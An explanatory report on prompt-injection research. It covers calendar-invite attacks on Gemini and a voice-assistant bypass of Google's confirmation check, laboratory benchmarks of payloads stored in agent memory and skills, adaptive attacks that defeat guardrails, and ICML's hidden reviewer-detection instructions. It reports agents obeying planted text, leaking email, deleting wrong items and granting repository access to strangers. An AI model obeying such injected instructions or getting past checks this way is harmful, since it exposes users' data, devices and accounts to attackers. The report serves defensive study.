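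An invitation can also outlast a single chat, because it stays in the calendar and Gemini may read it again each time the user asks about events. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which compares such attacks with the stages of conventional malware, classes this as persistence that depends on retrieval and is not guaranteed. For example, if the user asks about a different week, Gemini may not retrieve the invitation.

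### Google's layers of defence

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement included in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products. Google nevertheless treated them as a high priority. It extended user confirmation to risky actions, tightened its checks on links and deployed classifiers to detect injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks, with many variations, to test the changes. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, said "we fixed this issue before it could be exploited", according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*.

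These measures were part of a larger design. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) sets out five layers, on top of training that makes the model itself more resistant:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove the affected content before Gemini answers.
- Extra instructions around the content remind the model to do the user's task and ignore commands in the material.
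- Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, and it removes suspicious links from its answers.
- Certain actions, such as deleting a calendar event, can require the user's explicit confirmation.
- A notice tells the user when Gemini has blocked an attack, with a link to an explanation.

The first two layers depend on a model recognising an attack, which it may fail to do. SecurityWeek reported that when Google DeepMind researchers let attacks adapt to the defences around the older Gemini 2.0, the attacks' success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases. Google responded by training Gemini 2.5 on automatically generated attacks.

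In January 2026, the security company Miggo described a calendar invitation containing instructions that lay dormant until the user asked a routine question about their schedule. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings and put the summary in a new event. In many company configurations, the attacker could read that event. The delay came before Gemini read the invitation, so the attack did not have to outlast a block that lasted only one turn. The attack got past the separate model that Google used to detect malicious prompts, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). Google confirmed the flaw and addressed it.

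In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, groups user confirmation with link checks and rules about which tools may follow one another. Google calls these defences deterministic and can change them through a central configuration without retraining a model. A rule that deleting an event always needs approval still applies when every classifier has missed the payload. Gavish also writes that indirect injection is not "the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". His article describes tests of Workspace apps with and without each defence, but gives no success rates.

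### The voice assistant

Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the calendar attacks, later tested Google's new defences. *Gemini's Secret Affair*, which his employer SafeBreach published on 3 June 2026, describes attacks on Gemini's voice assistant on Android phones. The assistant can read out notifications, so an attacker could deliver a payload by sending the victim a message through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or almost any other messaging app.

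After Google's fix, Gemini refused every time Yair tried ordinary delayed tool invocation. It appeared to check whether the user's reply made sense as permission for the action. Yair worked out this logic by trial and error and found a way to pass the check without the user understanding what they had agreed to. He called the new class of attack fake context alignment.

He used it to restore most of the effects from the calendar study, including opening windows, controlling a boiler and lights, and starting a Zoom video stream. The Zoom attack also got past a newer check on the links that Gemini opens, although for the video the researchers had set up the test phone so that a trusted web address led to their own server. Without any of these tools, injected text could also make Gemini read out a false message as if it came from one of the victim's real contacts, and a driver who was only listening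 would have little reason to doubt it.

Two of the new effects could outlast the conversation. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory, and it created a task that would read the user's recent messages every evening. The memory belongs to the Google account, so a message received on a phone could also affect Gemini on the user's computer or smart speaker. SafeBreach reported that ordinary delayed tool invocation had failed to save memories or schedule tasks in the earlier study, and suspected that those features had a stricter check. Rehberger had used that technique to save false memories only a few months before. Google may have changed something in between, or the check may have differed between products.

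SafeBreach reported the flaws on 17 August 2025, less than eight weeks after Google sent its statement about the calendar attacks. Google again treated the report as a high priority, and on 14 November it confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, the fix ran on Google's servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attacks in practice. SafeBreach relies on Google's confirmation that the fix works. Google had also tested its previous fix against many variations of the calendar attacks, and Yair still found an approach that those tests had not covered.

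Yair's success also casts doubt on the lower ratings in the 2025 table. For those ratings, Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. These assumptions give an average likelihood score of about 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". Had the score reached 1.2, all four critical scenarios would have fallen only to high. The comparison is loose because Google's real defences were not identical to those in the paper. But Yair bypassed them without inside knowledge, and the skills of an experienced security researcher are much less rare than those assumed in the paper.

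### What a confirmation has to show

Confirmation is attractive because the assistant asks for consent instead of assuming that the user's next message gives it, which is the mistake delayed tool invocation exploits. In Google's published example, a user tells Gemini to delete everything on a Saturday, and Gemini lists the three events it found before deleting them. If an invitation had planted that request, a user who had only asked what was on this week would see a deletion they had never mentioned and could refuse it.

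Asking for permission protects the user only if they see the same request that the software records. In Yair's attack, the user believed they were answering a harmless question, but Gemini's safeguard treated the answer as permission to use a tool. SafeBreach concluded that developers must track everything an assistant communicates, including output that the user does not notice or cannot understand.

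Confirmation would probably be more reliable if it came from ordinary software outside the model. The software would describe the action in a fixed form and accept only a separate button press, so nothing said in the conversation could count as approval. This is awkward for a voice assistant, whose users may be driving. For actions such as opening a window, the assistant might have to wait until the user can look at a screen.

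Even an approval request that accurately describes an action may not help if the action looks normal, like the package installation that the developer approved in Cisco's Claude Code attack. SecurityWeek reported that Miggo's attack worked because the instructions resembled ordinary user requests to Gemini. If Gemini had asked the user to approve a new calendar event, the event could have looked like part of the job. The user would have had much more reason to refuse if Gemini had also disclosed that the instruction came from a stranger's invitation. Google's 2025 account says that risky actions may need approval but does not mention showing the user which text prompted them.

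One of the defences that Nassi and colleagues proposed comes closer to identifying where a request came from. The assistant would work out what it would do with and without the outside material, and ask for confirmation if the results differed. In the calendar attack, this would show that the assistant opened the windows only when the invitation was present. But legitimate requests also depend on outside material. A user who asks Gemini to add the dates in a school's email to the calendar wants the email to change the result. The comparison can detect that the email influenced the action, but someone still has to decide whether that influence was appropriate.

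Rehberger's rule would require approval for every sensitive action after untrusted text enters a chat. In an assistant that reads email, the rule could apply for most of the day, and users who approve dozens of harmless requests are likely to stop reading them. Nassi and colleagues left another proposal, a countdown with a cancel button, out of their risk calculation because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Confirmation has the same drawback, but it is safer when the user is not paying attention because the action does not go ahead without approval.

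*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes browser agents that read injected text on a web page and then approve a request for access that the user's task never called for. The user never sees the request, so wording it more clearly can't help them. The paper proposes that the server receiving the approval compare the access requested with the task the user set, a check that does not rely on the agent's judgement.

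Approving actions one at a time is also limited because an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. A user might let an agent read a contract and later let it send a file to a supplier, without realising that the file contains the contract's terms. The paper's proposed ledger would use a trusted record of where the data came from to show what the pending action completes, and would tie the approval to that exact action. Yair's scheduled task raises a similar problem over time, since one mistaken approval set up a daily reading of the user's messages.

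Users who don't need a tool can avoid these problems by removing it. Kaspersky, which sells phone security software, reviews both SafeBreach studies in *Attacks on Gemini* and lists settings that limit what Gemini can read and do. A user can revoke its access to notifications, disconnect the calendar, or disable the utilities that open apps and change phone settings. Without access to notifications, Gemini can't read out a poisoned message, however well disguised. But many people gave it that access so it could read their genuine messages aloud, and they would lose that feature.

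## Laboratory tests of stored instructions and of the filters meant to catch them

Almost none of the published demonstrations included a success rate. In laboratory tests, researchers measure one by running attacks hundreds of times in a sandbox, a closed environment with simulated accounts, emails and users. A single rate can mislead because saving the payload, loading it again and acting on it are separate steps.

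### Three rates multiplied together

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* Their benchmark, XSPI-Bench, has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. The agent had a memory, a folder of working files and 14 tools. In the first session, it received a request containing the payload and could save something from it. The researchers then discarded the conversation, kept only the persistent state, and started a new session with a harmless request. They ran every case three times on each of five models.

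The write rate is the share of attempts in which the agent saved the payload. The incorporation rate is the share of saved payloads that entered the model's context in the new session, and the activation rate is the share of those that achieved the attacker's aim. The product of the three rates is the success rate of the whole attack.

The table gives the results for online shopping, in per cent.

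| Model | Write rate | Incorporation rate | Activation rate | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 50.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 62.1 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3 | 74.4 | 39.6 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5 | 98.7 | 68.8 | 66.2 |

GLM-5.1 saved the payload in 37.0% of attempts, the saved payload came back in 93.3% of cases, and the model then acted on it 100% of the time, so the attack succeeded in about 35% of attempts overall. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding rates were 96.3%, 74.4% and 39.6%, or about 28% overall. The totals are fairly close, but the two models have nearly opposite weaknesses. Llama-3.1-8B saved almost every payload but usually did not act on it, while GLM-5.1 saved far fewer but acted on every one that came back. A check on what enters memory would therefore do more for Llama-3.1-8B,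 while GLM-5.1 would remain vulnerable to payloads that enter its memory by any other route.

Across all models and settings, 41.9% of attacks succeeded. The averages ranged from 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B in travel to 73.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in finance.

Xie and colleagues also looked at why attacks failed. When an agent did not save a payload, it had explicitly refused in 71.3% of cases. When an agent did not retrieve a saved payload, it had usually (79.4%) never searched its memory. When an agent retrieved a payload but the payload had no effect, the most common reason (52.7%) was that the agent kept to the criteria it was already using. Only the refusals clearly show caution about the payload. An agent that did not search its memory in one session may still retrieve the payload in a later one.

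Payloads stored in files or memories that the agent loads automatically came back every time, while those it had to search for came back about half the time. This supports Anthropic's decision to remove user memories from Claude Code's system prompt after Cisco reported MemoryTrap. It also suggests that the change reduces the risk from other stored payloads but doesn't eliminate it.

Success depended even more on what the attacker tried to change. Attempts to change a fact the agent relied on succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for its actions and 6.8% for its preferences. An agent has little basis for rejecting a stored fact, but a planted preference had to override the criteria it was already using to choose.

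The researchers then tried four open-source guardrails, separate classifiers that inspect text and flag suspected attacks. The guardrails detected between 0.0% and 14.8% of the payloads at intake, and between 0.4% and 36.2% at activation, when the stored text had returned to the model's context. PIGuard had the highest detection rate at both stages. The activation figures cover only payloads that the agent had saved and loaded, so the higher rates do not prove that a late check works better. Part of the difficulty is that a false fact contains no command, so a classifier trained on known injection attacks may not flag it.

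### Delayed attacks on models that resist immediate ones

A model can do well in an ordinary prompt injection test and still be vulnerable to a stored payload. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate and delayed attacks, with 1,896 test instances and seven models. In the immediate version, the agent had to carry out the attack during the request in which it read the payload. In the delayed versions, the payload stayed in the conversation, in memory or in a reusable skill until the user made another request.

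The tests covered three kinds of attack: a planted instruction, an instruction missing some details that the agent had to get from the user, and a corrupted fact. The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Immediate | Delayed, in conversation | Delayed, in memory | Delayed, in a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| Instruction with missing details | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
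| Corrupted fact | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

Li and colleagues report an average of 26.8% for planted instructions, compared with 8.8% for the immediate version. The 26.8% includes the immediate runs, so it understates the gap. The three delayed settings alone average about 33%.

Some individual models showed a much larger gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 6.2% of the immediate instructions but 92.6% of those stored in a skill. GPT-5.4 carried out 3.7% of the immediate instructions and about 35% of those in memory or a skill, but none of those left in the conversation. The delay may not explain all of these differences, because the researchers worded the payload differently for each setting.

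In the missing-details attack, the user unwittingly helps a second time by giving the agent the details it needs. In one run, the user asked Qwen3.5-Plus to find coffee shops. The agent first asked for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator, gave that collaborator access, and then listed the coffee shops. Agents obtained all the details they needed in 50.9% of the delayed runs. But the user was another language model instructed to cooperate, and a real person might question why a search for coffee shops required details about a code repository.

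A corrupted fact can be harder to notice, because the agent performs the task the user asked for but on the wrong target. In another run, the user wanted to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deleted the product whose ID the attacker had supplied.

Users could not judge an agent's security from how well it completed their tasks. Gemini 3 Flash completed the user's tasks in 65.2% of runs, and attacks on it succeeded in 55.6%. Qwen3.5-Flash completed them in 66.0%, but attacks on it succeeded in only 11.2%.

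In most of these tests, the trigger was the next request. The researchers also tested payloads that agents had saved but not yet acted on, by starting a fresh session with two of the models and giving each agent another harmless request. For instructions planted in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, this raised the share of saved payloads that had succeeded from 41.0% to 85.6%. For skills, the share rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. Starting a new session therefore does not remove a saved attack, and one that fails at first may succeed later, at least from memory.

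The researchers extended the gap to as many as 20 interactions in tests with false facts. Success fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the false fact was in the conversation, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill.

A language model simulated the tools in the main benchmark, so Li and colleagues repeated part of it in OpenCode, an agent framework that people use for real work. The file, database and web operations there were real, though the data were synthetic and the workspaces isolated. Attacks still succeeded in 40.0% of 150 cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2, so the vulnerability was not a product of the simulated tools.

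The researchers tested three defences on four of the models, where the baseline attack success rate was 31.8%. Adding safety rules to the agent's prompt reduced the rate to 21.4%, and a guardrail that checked what the tools returned reduced it to 19.8%. The most effective defence was a monitor that checked tool output and also inspected every proposed change to memory or skills, blocking those it judged unsafe. It reduced the rate to 16.4%, about half the baseline.

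### False memories about the user

Of the studies in this group, *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a carried attack, because the user attaches or links the document. The payload in the document is designed to make the assistant save a false memory about that user. The researchers created 700 cases by pairing documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories. In 500 cases, the memory was meant to affect what the assistant said or believed about the user, and in the other 200, what an agent did with its tools.

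When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories in the first group and 91.5% in the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the first group and 6.5% of the second. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when the researchers ran it in a software setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, and every model's rate was lower when a separate program decided what to remember.

Whether a memory manager selected the false memory depended mostly on what the user asked for later. It did so at least 90% of the time for related requests and 3% to 18% of the time for unrelated ones. Once a memory from the second group was in the context, it changed the agent's actions in 60% to 89% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. A note about pickles would therefore probably affect Ines's grocery order but not her tax questions.

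For related requests, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases in the first group and 3.0% to 66.0% in the second. The success rate never exceeded 5% for unrelated requests. An attacker therefore does best with a payload about something the user does regularly, such as shopping.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the 6.8% that Xie and colleagues found for preferences, because Xie and colleagues' payloads had to override the criteria for a choice the agent was making. Pulipaka and colleagues planted memories that, like the pickle note, appeared to record what the user wanted, which an assistant is supposed to take into account.

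The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, these figures show that the results carry over to real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

The protection from prompt-based defences varied with the prompt, the model and the attack. When simply told not to form memories from outside content, GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false memories in the first group. A prompt refined by automated search cut this to 0.0%. It also cut Kimi-K2.6's rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose again to 64.6% when the attack could adapt to the new prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero under the same adaptive attack, so testing the refined prompt only on those two models would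 have missed this weakness.

Two detection methods looked more promising. The first, a scanner based on the open model Gemma-4-26B, searches a document for the payload before the assistant reads it. It scored above 0.96 out of 1 for locating the payload. The second uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a document. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes require access to the model's internals, so only the company that runs a closed model could use them on it.

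### Zeros that do not show resistance

An attack success rate of zero may only mean that the model had no opportunity to do harm. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated office. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up company rules and save any it found. One document contained a false rule that would send copies of email to the attacker. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email.

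Seven models leaked the email in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more leaked it at least once. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked it, even when Leong increased the runs to 40 per model. But after the first session, their memories contained the attacker's address in 40, 33 and 31 of those runs, respectively.

These agents had sent almost no email. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no project news to put in it, so an agent could follow the request without deciding who should receive the message. In a follow-up, the user supplied the news and asked the agent to send the email. As a control, Leong included GPT-5.1, which had leaked every time in the original test.

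| Model | Asked to draft: sent any email | Asked to draft: leaked | Asked to send: sent any email | Asked to send: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the follow-up, GPT-5.4 went from a perfect score to the worst possible one. The follow-up changed both the content and the permission to send, so it cannot separate their effects, and Leong designed it after seeing the first results. Despite these limitations, the original zeros are still not evidence that these models would reject the false rule.

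Whether the agent leaked seemed to depend heavily on what it had written in its memory. With GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, the agent had stored the rule as an unqualified directive in 17 follow-up runs, and 11 of those leaked. In the other 23 runs, it had stored a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or nothing that named the attacker's address, and none of those leaked. GPT-5.4 stored a directive every time and leaked every time, so it offers no comparison. This association doesn't establish cause, because whatever made an agent write a cautious note may also have made it act cautiously later.

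Counting saved payloads appears to be too crude a measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 stored the attacker's address only inside security warnings. A test that just searched the memory for the address would have recorded these as successful writes.

Errors in the testing produced two other false counts of zero leaks. In an early trial, 21 models leaked nothing in 210 runs because the malicious document was not in the collection that the agents searched. In a later trial, a bug in the memory tool deleted the rule and kept only its label. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it. Leong reran the affected tests of all 29 models and withdrew the earlier figures.

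Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 leaked in one of ten runs, GPT-5.1 in all ten and GPT-5.2 in five. With ten runs each, the smaller differences mean little, but the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is too large to plausibly be chance, though it could still come from how OpenAI was running the models that day.

### What a filter can see

Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models in 5,040 runs, including controls without an attack. All nine models had been vulnerable in an earlier screening, so the results do not show how well a typical model would do. Results for two of the nine did not hold up on a later test. For the other seven, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time without a defence and 100% of the time with five of the six defences.

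Two of the defences filtered the user's message, so they could not have stopped the attack, whose payload came from a document search. If the user had pasted the document into the chat, these filters would at least have checked it.

Two more defences did examine the document, one using a classifier built from 60 examples and the other using a small language model as a judge. Neither ever flagged the document, which looked like an ordinary company policy, and a somewhat larger judge also missed it every time. Leong then showed it to three much larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each identified it as malicious in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms over harmless documents. This is encouraging, but each model saw the same malicious document 50 times and judged it separately from any working agent.

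The fifth defence added security rules to the agent's prompt and protected none of the seven models. A separate experiment tested a more specific instruction not to follow email rules from memory. With that instruction, GPT-5.1 leaked in none of 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini leaked in all 50.

Only removing the tool that reads stored memories worked, cutting the attack's success rate to zero for all seven. But when Leong tested this defence on other models through Amazon's cloud service, three went back to the document collection, found the false rule again and leaked the email in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs. In another experiment, GPT-5.1 did the same in about three quarters of its runs, and stopped when it lost document search as well. Removing tools can block the attack if it cuts off every route to the payload, but an agent that can neither recall its memories nor search documents is much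 less useful.

### Changing what the agent remembers

A less drastic option is to control what goes into memory. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated email assistant. The assistant read one malicious email, then handled up to 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned a sensitive topic such as tax or health. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent the user's private details to the attacker.

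Even after 100 sessions, the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of memory. For GPT-5-mini, the range was 15% to 85%. The success rate varied with the order of the sessions but did not steadily decline as their number grew.

The researchers used an automated search to tailor the attack to each memory type and each defence. The table shows how well four defences worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 sessions. The last column gives the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task for an assistant that searches its past conversations for relevant passages. All figures are percentages.

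| Defence | Attack success across memory types | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100 | 99 |
| Store only the user's messages | 5–10 | 89 |
| Store nothing from a session that read email | 0–5 | 71 |
| Cut each stored item to 80 characters | 20–85 | 89 |
| Track untrusted content and block sending | 0 | 71 |

The length limit was the weakest, because the search could find a payload short enough to fit. Tracking untrusted content stopped every attack, but it also prevented the assistant from reading an email and then answering it without the user's intervention. The averages do not show losses of this kind. An assistant that stored only the user's messages often could not recall its own earlier suggestions, although its average of 89% suggests little loss of usefulness. That would be a serious defect for someone using it to work on a plan over several weeks.

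All the defences except the length limit depend on knowing which text came from outside. Das and colleagues assumed that the user was trustworthy and that the attacker could only send email. But if Ines pastes the recipe into the chat, a rule that stores only what the user wrote will store the line about pickles too. The session would also count as clean if the assistant read no email during it. These defences could be very effective against a malicious email yet do nothing when a user pastes in the same words, unless some record of their origin came with them.

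### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Researchers often test a filter on a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing the text until it gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted in this way. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adaptive attacks.

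One defence marks text according to whether it is trusted, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attacks from a standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Guardrails did little better. The attack got past Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Many of the successful payloads looked like ordinary business text, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless material. Combining several guardrails did not solve the problem.

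The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people together defeated the defences in every scenario. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of these scenarios. People may therefore find weaknesses that an automated test has missed.

These attackers had advantages that someone planting text on a website might lack. Their automated search received each detector's confidence score and had plenty of computing power to keep trying. Someone who hides a line in a recipe may never learn whether a filter caught it, but three of the four guardrails are publicly available, so that attacker can practise on a copy before publishing. The tested attacks also only had to work within a single session, whereas a stored payload has to get past the filter and still work after the agent has saved it, perhaps in different words.

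Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Much of the text that people might carry by accident could be this kind of attack. But it would be a mistake to give an agent more authority because it has a filter.

### The person missing from the tests

None of the five studies of stored payloads involved a person carrying one by accident. Xie and colleagues put the payload in the request, Li and colleagues in the output of a tool, Das and colleagues in an email, and Leong in a company's documents. Pulipaka and colleagues put it in a document that the user supplied, but that user was scripted and always supplied it. The later requests were also scripted or generated. Real users might delete a strange memory, refuse to answer an odd question or abandon the task. They might also approve things that a researcher would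 expect them to question.

Most of the models were smaller or older than the best ones available in December 2026. Leong tested some of the more recent models in October, and several did not store the attacker's rule. But the jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 suggests that the next version of a model won't necessarily be safer. Attacks may also improve, and except for Das and colleagues, the researchers mostly measured stored attacks with fixed payloads.

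The tests leave out the person who carries the payload, and this affects the figures more than the age of the models does. The success rate in XSPI-Bench is the product of three rates, but the success of a carried attack also depends on a fourth, the share of people who pick up the payload and give it to an agent. With an average success rate of 41.9%, there would be about four successful attacks per thousand visitors to a website if one visitor in a hundred did this, and about four per million if one in a hundred thousand did. No laboratory test shows which figure is closer to the truth.

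## Hidden text in conference papers as a field test

In early 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) counted how often people gave hidden instructions to AI models in the course of their own work. The organisers put a hidden instruction in the papers they sent out for review. If a reviewer gave one of these papers to a model and copied the answer into a review, the review would probably contain evidence of this. Nobody scripted the reviewers' behaviour. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 24,661 submitted papers and 17,886 reviewers.

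### How the test worked

ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of AI. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage. Under the permissive policy, they could use one to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML assigned the conservative policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either. It warned that it might reject the papers of reviewers who broke their assigned policy.

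*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers looked for violations. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF they added an instruction, hidden from human readers, for any model to include both phrases in its review. They then searched the submitted reviews for the phrases. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

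The PDF carried the payload, a request for two phrases. The test could detect something only if the reviewer gave the PDF to a model and then sent the model's words to the conference.

### 795 reviews

The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the phrases appeared in more than half of the reviews each had submitted.

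ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, each because its "reciprocal reviewer" had broken the no-AI policy. Many ICML reviewers are reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other people's papers to submit their own.

Some accounts give the number of these reviewers as 506 and others as 398. The confusion comes from the first version of the post by Agarwal and colleagues, which described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers. They corrected it on 26 March. The 497 papers belonged to 398 reciprocal reviewers, and the other 108 people were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

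The post describes the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews. That figure understates how often reviewers who were barred from using AI broke the rule, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use it. According to Kim and colleagues, there were roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, which makes the share about 1.5%. About 63% of ICML's reviewers were under that policy, so the 506 reviewers were between 4% and 5% of that group.

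The same test found the phrases in about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, or nearly 1,000 reviews. ICML did not punish anyone for these, but they are just as useful for measuring how people carry hidden text. They bring the total to nearly 1,800 reviews, about 2% of the reviews in both groups combined.

### The odds of a false match

ICML rejected papers because of two phrases in a review, so it needed to be confident that reviewers had not written those phrases by chance. It used a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary detectors of AI text rely on style, so they may repeatedly and wrongly flag reviews by someone who happens to write like a model. Rao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the phrase at random. If a human-written review contains 5 phrases from a dictionary of 100,000, the chance that the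 organisers drew one of them is 5 in 100,000, whatever the reviewer's style.

Even a small chance of error per review can add up over thousands of reviews. Rao and colleagues therefore limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of falsely flagging even one review in the collection. A standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the reviews, but it doesn't work here. Rao and colleagues tried one dictionary of 109,989 invented citations on 10,022 reviews from another machine learning conference, ICLR 2021. With a permitted error of 1%, the correction would allow the test to flag only reviews that contained at most 0.11 dictionary entries. A review must contain at least one entry to match, so the test could never flag anything.

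Their alternative is to count the dictionary entries in all the reviews together. The total must not exceed the permitted error multiplied by the size of the dictionary. For the ICLR reviews, that limit was about 1,100 and the total was about 320, so the organisers could have checked every review. If the total is too high, the method excludes some reviews or dictionary entries before anyone looks up which entry belongs to which paper.

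ICML made chance matches even rarer by requiring two phrases. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases has about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so a review that happened to use exactly two of the phrases would have a one in 14.4 billion chance of matching the pair assigned to that paper. A review with ten of the phrases contains 45 pairs, which would raise the chance to about one in 320 million.

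Agarwal and colleagues calculated a family-wise error rate of 0.0001 for all the reviews under the conservative policy. Eight dictionary phrases in each of the 53,000 reviews, which make 28 pairs per review, would give about that rate.

Rao and colleagues also tested their method on real reviews of papers without hidden instructions. They used the 10,022 reviews from 2021 and 28,028 from 2024, and mixed 100 marked AI-written reviews into each set. When the marks were invented citations and the permitted error was 1%, the test caught all the marked reviews and falsely flagged none of the others.

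A match is therefore very strong evidence that a model processed the paper and that some of the model's output ended up in the review. It does not show how much of the review the model wrote. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### Why 795 is a minimum

Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tested whether leading models would follow the hidden instruction. Most did so more than 80% of the time. If the models reviewers used followed it 80% of the time, the 795 detected reviews would imply about 990 produced this way (795 ÷ 0.8). At 95%, the total would be about 840. The true rate is uncertain because it depends on which models the reviewers used and how those models read the PDF.

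This correction accounts only for models that ignored the instruction, not for reviewers who removed a phrase while editing or who found the instruction and worked around it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that doing so was not difficult, especially since the method was public for almost the whole review period. They thought the test might catch only some of the most careless cases, in which the reviewer copied the model's answer directly.

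Asking a second model to reword the review doesn't necessarily remove the evidence. When Rao and colleagues tried this with three models from 2024 and 2025, an invented citation survived in 94% to 100% of reviews, though a prescribed opening sentence never did.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much reviewers had used AI by surveying participants after the review process ended and by running samples of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The Pangram figures in the table come from about 500 reviews under each policy, written by reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to a policy.

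| Measure | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-written or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

These rows measure different things. A reviewer who used a model only to correct the grammar of a finished review would count in the second row, but might never have given the model the paper. Detectors like Pangram often class human writing as AI-written if a model has polished it. The survey is also limited, because only 1,486 people answered and the organisers excluded anyone they had caught. But the gaps between the rows are so large that the hidden phrases probably missed most of the forbidden AI use.

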